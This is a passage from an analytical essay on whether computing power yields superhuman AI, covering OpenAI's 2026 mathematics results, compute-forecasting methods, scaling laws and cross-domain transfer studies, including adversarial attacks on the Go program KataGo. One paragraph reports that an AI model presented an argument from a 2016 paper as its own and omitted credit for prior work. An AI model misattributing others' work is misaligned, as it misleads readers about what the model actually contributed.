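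According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to forcing only after hearing rumours of his work. OpenAI confirms that a rumour prompted its effort, but says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It points out that its proofs differ significantly from theirs and that its Euler result needs no force. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that a later OpenAI investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts.

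Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but either way the agents had human ideas to work from. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing ways to make fluids blow up with a rough force, and the agents could read published papers. The rumour also helped, because it suggested that a solution was within reach and that the problem might be worth using computing power on.

Mathematicians had raised similar complaints before September. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's August result on packing balls in spaces of very high dimension relies on an argument from a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, but the model presented the argument as its own. After the Erdős result in May, the mathematician Melanie Wood said that the model had not credited very similar ideas already in the literature. The models' success therefore came partly from their large store of human mathematics,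 rather than from raw computation alone. This doesn't make the proofs worthless, since human mathematicians also build on earlier work.

### Was it brute force?

*Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, a commentary Marcus published in May, described AI mathematics as systematic, patient exploration of areas too exhausting to interest most people. The Navier–Stokes run, which used 10,000 agents, seems to fit this description.

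But the model must have recognised promising directions early and ignored nearly everything else, because it couldn't have tried every possibility by brute force. If a search used one token on each alternative, 37 yes-or-no choices in a row would use up all 130 billion tokens, and a 166-page proof involves far more choices than that.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, the October results fit the charge even less well, because a single agent found most of them with about three hours' worth of computation. But Engadget quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advising people to "treat any claims about one-shotting problems with a single agent as unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

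His objection doesn't affect the theorems, since anyone can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, but it does affect the estimate of the computation they required. If OpenAI's staff had tried many prompts per problem or helped the agents, three hours would be a large underestimate. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results and an overall estimate of the computation. It did not release the full prompts, the amount of computation used for each problem or the list of failures, although its advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose prompts and compute. OpenAI says it is working towards releasing the model responsibly.

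Some evidence from public models makes the account more plausible. A user quoted by thezvi says that agents running on publicly available OpenAI and Anthropic models had already solved some of the same problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of publicly available agents a field of optimisation theory or physical science, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written so much that the two researchers expected a full review to take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. The results were mostly routine advances, so they support the claim that agents can work alone, but not that they can solve famous problems in three hours.

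### Superhuman at which part of mathematics?

The case for superhuman performance is strongest in proving or disproving statements that someone else has already formulated. Where the model really solved an open problem, it quickly did what every mathematician who had tried had failed to do. The results cover algebra, number theory, logic, topology and theoretical computer science, so the model's skill is not limited to one kind of problem. However, it apparently failed on most of the 4,000 problems. Without knowing which ones, nobody can tell whether the failures are concentrated in particular areas or whether people would find some of those problems easier.

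Assessments from before September were less favourable. In June, the mathematicians behind First Proof, a test of research-level problems, ran a second round with the publicly available models. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that the models' best work had improved, but that they also produced "copious amounts of garbage". These models were weaker than the one OpenAI used in the autumn. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, told Sky News before the October release that AI had risen over the year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to near that of a top researcher.

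Other parts of a mathematician's work are harder to measure. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* said its data could not show whether a model makes interesting conjectures, generalises existing results or carries techniques between distant fields. Today's models may have these abilities even though the tests could not detect them. Thezvi, who is otherwise very impressed, concedes that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures.

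Explanation is a clearer weakness. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR in September that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof, and Gómez-Serrano said the paper "doesn't teach us much". Tao has argued that the bottleneck in mathematics is moving from finding arguments to verifying and explaining them and getting the community to accept them. If he is right, the models have become superhuman at finding arguments, which used to be the bottleneck, while people still do much of the rest of the work.

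### How much was computing power?

More thinking time clearly helps. It improved the 2025 olympiad model, and OpenAI chose to use a lot of it for Navier–Stokes. But most of the October results needed only a modest amount, which suggests that training explains much of the improvement over earlier models. OpenAI describes the new model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and says its training began on 28 August and was still under way in September.

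Neither of OpenAI's two announcements gives the model's architecture, size or training compute. The previous year's olympiad model was a general-purpose language model, and its developers credited reinforcement learning and longer thinking, both of which the loose reading of "without new architectures" allows. The new model may be a larger model of the same kind. It may equally include an undisclosed change in design, in which case the results would count against the claim on either reading.

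The mathematical results of 2026 therefore strongly support the idea that AI can become superhuman in a demanding domain, but they give much weaker support to the idea that computing power alone is enough. OpenAI could test the second idea directly by running one fixed model on the 4,000 problems with half an hour, three hours and thirty hours of thinking for each, and publishing how many it solves at each level. To separate the effect of training compute from that of better methods, it would also have to train models of the same design with different amounts of compute.

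## Can forecasters tell in advance how much computing power is enough?

To predict when computing power will make a system superhuman at a task, forecasters need to know how much computation the task requires and how fast the supply is growing. The supply is fairly easy to measure, but nobody can measure the requirement until some system has the skill. Forecasters therefore infer the requirement from the human brain, the progress of earlier programs or the results of smaller models.

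### Estimates from the brain

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, which does a similar job to robot-vision programs. The retina detects about a million edges and movements in an image, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS.

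Getting from this figure to a date for intelligent machines requires assuming that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work for its size as the retina, and that programmers will make good use of hardware soon after they can afford it. Moravec supported the second assumption by pointing out that from 1960 to 1990 most AI researchers worked with about 1 MIPS and made little progress, and that programs that read text and recognised speech became good once the machines got faster.

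He also checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a computer running at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so Deep Blue's close match with Kasparov seemed to support the estimate.

Better software has since undermined this check. Hippke calculates that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC. Going by Moravec's own figures, the computers that AI researchers used at the time probably ran at a few hundred MIPS. On that basis, world-championship chess needs a few millionths of the brain's computing power. The figure of a thirtieth reflected how good chess programs were in 1997.

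Moravec's hardware forecast has held up better. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions a second) before 2030, and by 2022 the best graphics card for gamers could do about 80 trillion floating-point operations a second. That is close, though an instruction and a floating-point operation are not quite the same unit. But nobody has written a program that makes one such card as generally capable as a person. So estimates based on the brain were far too high for chess and, so far, have been too low for general intelligence.

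Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six reference points, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists. They include all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved, and the computation one brain does in growing up. Cotra gave the most weight to three that start from the brain's speed and add what researchers know about training neural networks:

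training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model does for each second of experience. Cotra set it at 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of weights, about 3 × 10^14, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. H, the horizon length, is the number of seconds of experience in one example, or how long it takes to find out whether a change to the model helped. This is about a second for predicting the next word but may be years for running a company.

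The formula assumes that a network with the brain's computing power will acquire human-level abilities if it gets enough examples of the right length. Cotra considered any length, or horizon (H), from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates of the computation needed run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

A ten-million-fold range can still be useful, because effective compute would cross it in about seven years if it grew tenfold a year. The time depends heavily on the growth rate, and Cotra's estimate of that rate was too low. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), a retrospective on her report, explains that she expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, while later data give 10.7. Crossing the twelve orders of magnitude that Alexander says the forecast required would take 22 years at the first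 rate and 12 at the second.

About three quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at a factor of roughly 1.3 a year when it was closer to 3. In her main source, the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months, equivalent to a factor of about 1.7 a year. She lowered this because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a general ability. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

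Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. According to Alexander, a later version of the model gives 2030 once the growth rates are corrected, which he finds encouraging for forecasting. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much compute AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. No system is agreed to be AGI, so there is no known training compute to check the estimate against. The corrected date matches what many other forecasters now expect, which is weaker support than a match with the actual arrival of AGI.

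Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of such estimates, objected that new methods can't be treated as a multiplier on compute. *Bio Anchors*, an archive of the debate, quotes a challenge to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power but only 2006 technology. This should be possible if a decade of better algorithms were equivalent to only that much extra computing power, but it is almost certainly impossible because the older programs judged positions so poorly.

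### Extending the line in chess

Chess forecasters didn't need a theory of the brain because they could extrapolate the ratings of chess programs. David Levy, a chess master who in 1978 won a ten-year bet that no computer would beat him, plotted the programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line to the world champion's level. Whitley (1993), in a post to an online chess group, reports Levy's result and a poll taken at the 1989 computer chess championship. Ray Kurzweil also extrapolated the ratings, in *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. Open Philanthropy records a much earlier forecast by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI.

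| Forecaster | Year made | Basis | Forecast | Compared with 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | Judgement | Within 10 years | 30 years too early |
| Levy | 1986 | Past ratings | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| 43 computer scientists and strong players | 1989 | Judgement | 2005 on average | 8 years too late |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | Past ratings | By 2000 | Correct |

The average of 2005 leaves out people who gave no finite date, so it understates the group's scepticism. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that a panel of experts in 1984 could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. *Chess and Computers* records that when an interviewer asked Kasparov in 1989 whether a computer would one day be world champion, he answered "Ridiculous!"

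Four forecasts are a small sample, and people remember the good ones. Still, the two based on ratings did much better than the two based on judgement, because the ratings rose quickly. In a chart by Moravec, the rating of the best programs rises from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. At that rate, a forecaster who misjudges the required strength by 100 points gets the date wrong by only about two years.

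The line gives the right forecast only if improvements keep coming at the same pace, and not all of them came from hardware. Moravec says the number of move sequences that machines could explore rose ten-millionfold over the period, which is about 23 doublings. At the old rule of thumb of 50 to 70 points per doubling, that explains about 1,200 to 1,600 of the 1,900 points gained. The rest came from better programs. Levy didn't have to separate the hardware gains from the software gains as long as both continued.

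### Why Go surprised people

After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed it would take ten more years. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that year, noted that programs were improving by about one dan (a step in the ranking of strong players) a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

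Bostrom used essentially the same method as Levy. It worked in chess because programs kept improving with alpha-beta search from the 1950s until one beat Kasparov. In Go, the trend of 2014 came from Monte Carlo programs, which AlphaGo's neural networks soon made obsolete. Forecasters can't tell from the past ratings of one kind of program when somebody will invent a better kind, or how much better it will be.

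The computing power behind Go programs also jumped. Chess was glamorous, so large companies had long lent their best machines to it. Moravec lists IBM, AT&T, Cray and Intel among the sponsors since 1960, and the computing power behind the top chess programs rose fairly steadily as a result. Go programs mostly came from hobbyists and small university groups until Google joined in. DeepMind's standard multi-machine version of AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. Those machines already existed, but a forecaster who extended the hardware trend among Go programs would not have predicted this jump.

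### What a language-model scaling law predicts

A scaling law avoids some of these problems by holding the method fixed. Researchers train a series of small models in the same way, fit a curve to the results and extend it to predict the result for a larger model. For language models, the curve usually predicts the average error in guessing the next token. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its error on that token is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls.

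In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula of this kind:

error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the part no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. (Others have since refitted the data and got somewhat different constants.) For DeepMind's model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives an error of 1.94. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would use a hundred times the compute, and its error would be 1.81. In probabilities, the typical chance that the model gives the right token rises from about 14% to 16%.

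Such predictions can be very accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But the step from 14% to 16% doesn't show whether the larger model can prove a theorem. To predict that, researchers also need to know how the average error relates to the skill, and they have to measure this relationship separately for each skill. OpenAI did this for a set of programming problems and could predict GPT-4's pass rate on them, but warned that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

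### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some skills can't be forecast from smaller models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of short sums, for example, models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

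Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied a year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability q^10, which is 0.1% when q is 50%, 11% when q is 80%, and 60% when q is 95%. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers will therefore show scores near zero for a long time and then a jump, even if q rises smoothly.

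When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for the same outputs, the jumps largely disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Genewein and colleagues accept that the scoring produces at least some of the apparent jumps.

This only partly helps forecasters. All-or-nothing scoring is often what matters, since one false step invalidates a proof. Forecasters who can measure q in small models and know how many steps a task has can extrapolate q and calculate when a model will complete the whole task. But nobody knows how many steps the proof of an unproved theorem will take. This may be one reason the mathematical results of 2026 were so hard to predict.

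### Predicting test scores

Individual tests have a further drawback: good models soon reach the top of the scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index deals with this by combining many tests. The method, which Ho and colleagues published in 2025, gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses them so that

score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

fits the known results as well as possible. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests, much as Elo ratings compare players who have never met. Genewein and colleagues consider this a sound basis for extrapolation.

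The index summarises a model's abilities in one number, so it suits models whose abilities rise together. It is much less useful for a system like Stockfish, or for predicting the first field in which a general model will overtake every expert. The curve may show how many points next year's models will gain, but forecasters still have to find out how many points a model needs to beat the best mathematician.

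Panels of forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best score on the MATH benchmark of mathematical problems in June 2022. Their median forecast was about 13%, and the actual score was 50%. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

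Although these forecasts were all too late, shortening every forecast by instinct would be risky, because Simon's forecast for chess was thirty years too early.

### How fast is compute growing?

Genewein and colleagues use a figure of tenfold annual growth in effective compute, which combines three trends that are not equally well established. Compute per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.5 a year for six decades, but the growth in spending (a factor of 2.5) and the gains from better algorithms (a factor of 3) have only about a decade of data behind them. The researchers warn that multiplying the factors also multiplies their uncertainties.

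Small changes in the assumptions have large effects. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as one estimate for modern models suggests, effective compute grows 22.5-fold a year. If spending stops growing, it grows 4.5-fold. Over ten years, tenfold annual growth multiplies effective compute by 10 billion, while 4.5-fold growth multiplies it by about 3.4 million. Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful because transformers have a measured advantage at large scale.

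Even tenfold annual growth in compute need not produce explosive progress. In the board-game experiments, each tenfold increase in training compute added a fixed number of Elo points, so exponential growth in compute would produce linear gains in strength. Genewein and colleagues think capability could grow anywhere from linearly to exponentially.

### What could slow it down

The financial limit is the easiest to calculate. If spending grows 2.5-fold a year, it rises by a factor of about 9,500 in a decade. A developer that spends $1 billion on a project now would then have to spend $9.5 trillion, nearly a third of what the United States produces in a year. Spending growth will have to slow before then unless AI earns enough to pay for it. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI will earn that much.

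Training text may run out sooner. The Chinchilla paper showed that a developer with more compute should increase model size and training text in about equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times the text. The compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so the text would have to double every year. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. Yearly doubling from the 1.4 trillion tokens used for Chinchilla in 2022 would exhaust that supply in under eight years, around the end of this decade.

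Genewein and colleagues think models may be able to produce much of the missing data. A model that thinks for longer, or practises in a simulation, can produce answers better than its usual ones and learn from them, as AlphaZero did without any human games. Training naively on a model's own output, however, can make the next model worse. The data shortage should therefore matter least in domains with a good verifier, which are also the most likely to produce a narrow superintelligence.

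As developers connect more chips, each one spends more time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so doubling the chips does not double the useful computation. Better chips are also getting harder to design. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, according to an estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite. But predictions that chip progress is about to end have a poor record. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers gave detailed reasons why it would soon end, and that similar warnings filled the press in 1996.

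In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI considered these limits together and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. They found that electric power was the tightest constraint, followed by chip production.

Cotra estimated the computing power needed with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 to 2030, a run of that size in 2030 would be equivalent to about 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is about a thousand times what she thought necessary if a model can learn from feedback that arrives within seconds, and about a ten-thousandth of what she thought necessary if the feedback takes years.

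## Does superhuman skill in one domain carry over to others?

AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so only the method carried over. The chess network can't play Go because its input describes 64 squares and its output rates 4,672 encoded moves, while the Go network takes in 361 points and rates 362 moves, including a pass.

A general algorithm can learn many tasks if it is trained on each, whereas a general system can already do many tasks or can pick them up with little further training. AlphaZero is a fairly general algorithm that produces narrow systems. The algorithm needs the exact rules of the game and can't deal with hidden cards, so it isn't suited to poker.

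When an algorithm is general but the skills it learns are not, superhuman skill in a hundred domains takes a hundred training runs, and each domain needs its own verifier and supply of practice. If skill carried over from one domain to the next, later domains would need less training, or none.

### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's designers partly did, or by giving the system practice. At the extreme, a table of the right answers to an exam would get full marks but be useless for any other question.

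Chollet, as quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. By this definition, if two systems reach the same level of skill, the more intelligent one started with less relevant knowledge, practised less, or faced tests that differed more from its practice.

AlphaZero does badly by this standard. It played 44 million games against itself to learn chess, according to DeepMind's first report on it, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. One of Chollet's own examples is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat the world champions. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions had found strategies that beat it reliably.

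Superhuman skill is real however much practice it took, and someone who wants a theorem proved has no reason to care how much the prover needed. But by Chollet's argument, great skill at one task does not imply ability at others, because the skill may have come from practice that is useless elsewhere.

Chollet also designed a test, ARC, meant to be hard to pass just by training on large amounts of data. Each puzzle shows a few small coloured grids before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test, verified that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version. Models may have become much better at learning new rules from a few examples. But developers can also generate any number of similar puzzles for training, so we can't tell from the score alone how much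 of the skill came from that training.

### Two routes to a general system

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes two routes to general AI. On the task-based route, developers train systems on one task after another until they cover most of the tasks that matter. Ngo compares this to electricity, a general technology that people still had to adapt to each use. On the generalisation-based route, a system uses what it learned elsewhere to do new tasks with little or no training on them. His example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which learned to predict text and could then attempt tasks such as translation after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

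Ngo expected the task-based route to work well where data are plentiful. For work like running a company, he thought developers would have to rely on generalisation, because a system can't practise on millions of companies. He cited humans as evidence that this can work, since their brains evolved for life in small bands of hunter-gatherers and they now run companies and prove theorems.

Most real systems fall somewhere between task-based progress and generalisation, but the two lead to different predictions about narrow superintelligence. If progress is mainly task-based, superhuman systems could appear in one domain after another, first chess and then proteins and theorems, without skill in any of them spreading. If progress depends mainly on generalisation, skill spreads by default, and a system that was superhuman in one field would probably be unusually good at others.

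### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A program's skill may not cover all of its own domain, so it makes sense to check that before asking whether it reaches others. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this for KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, which learned by an improved version of AlphaZero's method.

Researchers trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. In ordinary self-play, a program learns from both sides of its games. This opponent instead played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions and moved up to stronger ones as it began winning.

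The first opponent exploited the way KataGo decided when to pass, and a simple extra rule stopped it. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the corrected program. The new opponent won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Training the opponent took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

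The opponent loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Elo ratings give each player a single number, so they can't represent this cycle, and KataGo's rating didn't reveal its weakness.

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the very last move before it. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the method from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

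Extra computing power helped KataGo only a little. It still lost 36 of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many as before. At that setting, each move takes more than an hour on good home hardware.

### Attempts to repair it

Starting in December 2022, KataGo's developer began 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which such an attack was under way. This worked against the original opponent, which won none of 50 games at one setting. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated KataGo, the opponent won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

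In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair after KataGo had received much more of the same training. They also tested two other repairs. A newly trained opponent won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another opponent, trained against a slightly earlier version, found an entirely different weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. That opponent won 91% of games, but only when KataGo searched far fewer positions.

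In their second repair, the researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, then KataGo against that opponent, for nine rounds. This made KataGo harder to beat. The final version beat every opponent from the earlier rounds, though the last opponent still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A separate opponent, trained outside these rounds with less than 5% of KataGo's compute, won 81% at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096.

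The third attempted fix was a new architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that the network might have learned a local test of whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer instead. They estimated that it played at the level of the best humans when given enough search, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained opponent still beat it in 78% of games using the same general method.

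That makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program whose only opponent plays as it does may never explore the positions where that way of playing fails. They suggest, but did not test, training against a varied population of opponents. They also mention concurrent work by Wu and colleagues, in which a hybrid of the two architectures was more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable.

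People can quickly learn to defend against these attacks. Tseng and colleagues say that the defense is easy to explain to a novice, and that the variants that defeated each repaired program look almost the same to a human player. The programs learned to handle the positions in their training games, but not a rule that covered the next variant. They went from superhuman play to playing worse than an amateur, even though the rules and the board hadn't changed.

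I think this is a very harsh test of KataGo. Its opponents could practise against a frozen copy of the program for as long as they liked. Nobody has been able to do that with a human champion, who might have similar weaknesses. In ordinary games KataGo is still far better than people. But a human champion who lost this way would be on guard in the next game, while KataGo loses again because its weights don't change between games. If KataGo's skill can fail to extend to an unusual arrangement of stones, there is little reason to expect the same training to produce skill at something other than Go.

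### Training a language model on mathematics

Skill in one domain seems more likely to carry over to others in a language model, because the model learns from text on nearly every subject before any specialised training. Researchers can train it further on mathematics and measure how its other abilities change.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other tasks. Of the many differences between the models, the type of training best predicted transfer. Gains transferred more in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often from a stronger model.

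To check this, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base separately with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, using the same roughly 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger Qwen model wrote solutions and the researchers kept those with the right final answer. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The table gives some of the scores in per cent. Its middle column is for the fine-tuned model that copied long reasoning.

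| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical exam questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
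| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both taught the model mathematics. Fine-tuning damaged many of its other abilities, including following instructions, while reinforcement learning raised every score in the table at least slightly.

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in an index:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

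For the model trained with reinforcement learning, the index is about 80 for other reasoning tasks and 29 for tasks that need little reasoning. Both figures are inflated, because relative gains are huge when a model starts from a very low score. The first index falls to about 15 without the planning test, and the second falls to about 5 without the conversation test.

The planning score also rose by about the same amount under fine-tuning, which hurt several other skills. Perhaps the original model could already plan but didn't give its answers in the form the test required. (One summary figure in the paper needs similar caution. It gives the reinforcement-learning model an average of 60 on the four other reasoning tests, but the four scores average 51.)

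The remaining gain is about 15 points in science and 11 in programming, with hardly any in medicine or following instructions. Skill in mathematics did transfer, but mostly to subjects that resemble it.

The researchers also looked at why fine-tuning does more damage than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains the model on solutions it wrote itself, so it can improve by making some of its existing choices more likely, whereas fine-tuning pushes it towards another model's way of writing. When asked to write a resignation email, the reinforcement-learning model departed from the original model's preferences at 14 tokens and the fine-tuned model at 158. Many of those 158 were words like "wait" and "alternatively", which are better suited to working through a mathematics problem.

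### Which domains benefit?

Huan and colleagues trained only on mathematics, so their experiment can't show whether training on other domains would give the same result. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They assembled GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a piece of code will do without running it) and questions about tables. They then trained separate Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, on 3,000 problems from each domain and tested every model on all six.

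The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when it was trained in another domain, but it improved substantially at logic, simulation and table tasks only when trained on them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the original training text covered mathematics, programming and science so extensively that almost any further training in reasoning helps the model draw on that material. This explanation fits the results well, but they did not test it directly by varying the original training text.

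Within mathematics and programming, training in other domains also helped most on the easier tests and much less on the hard ones. It brought almost no gain on the tests where the models started out worst. This is discouraging for the idea that superhuman skill will spread, since superhuman performance in a new field means doing well on the hardest problems.

The skills a model learns in training can be narrow. Open-Reasoner-Zero and the GURU model were trained from the same 32-billion-weight base, but Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained mainly on mathematics. It scored 47.5% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 34.9% for GURU. On zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to deduce who lives in which house from a list of clues, it scored 0.5%, while GURU scored 45.2%. GURU's training data included zebra puzzles, so its score reflects practice. But a person who did as well as Open-Reasoner-Zero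 in the mathematics competition would surely solve some zebra puzzles without any practice.

When the researchers trained the smaller model only on difficult mathematics, it scored 21.7% on AIME, compared with 15.8% after training on mathematics of mixed difficulty. But its score on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, was 73.1% instead of 82.3%. This is one pair of training runs, and the effect did not appear on every test, but it suggests that maximizing performance in one domain can reduce it in another.

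By contrast, a model trained on a mixture of all six domains usually did about as well in each domain as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. The mixed model was trained on six times as much data as each single-domain model, but it could learn six kinds of reasoning with little interference between them.

### New ability, or better use of an old one?

If mathematics training helps with programming, the model may have learned something new that applies to both, or it may have become more likely to use abilities it already had, such as checking its work. The second kind of transfer could never take a model beyond what its original training made possible.

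In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the base models they came from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in every model family and on every mathematics benchmark tested. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

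For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of its attempts. With 256 attempts at each problem, it has a 92% chance of solving each one. Training raises its success rate on the first problem to 80% and lowers its rate on the second to zero. Its average success rate with one attempt per problem has risen from 1% to 40%, but its average with 256 attempts has fallen from 92% to 50%.

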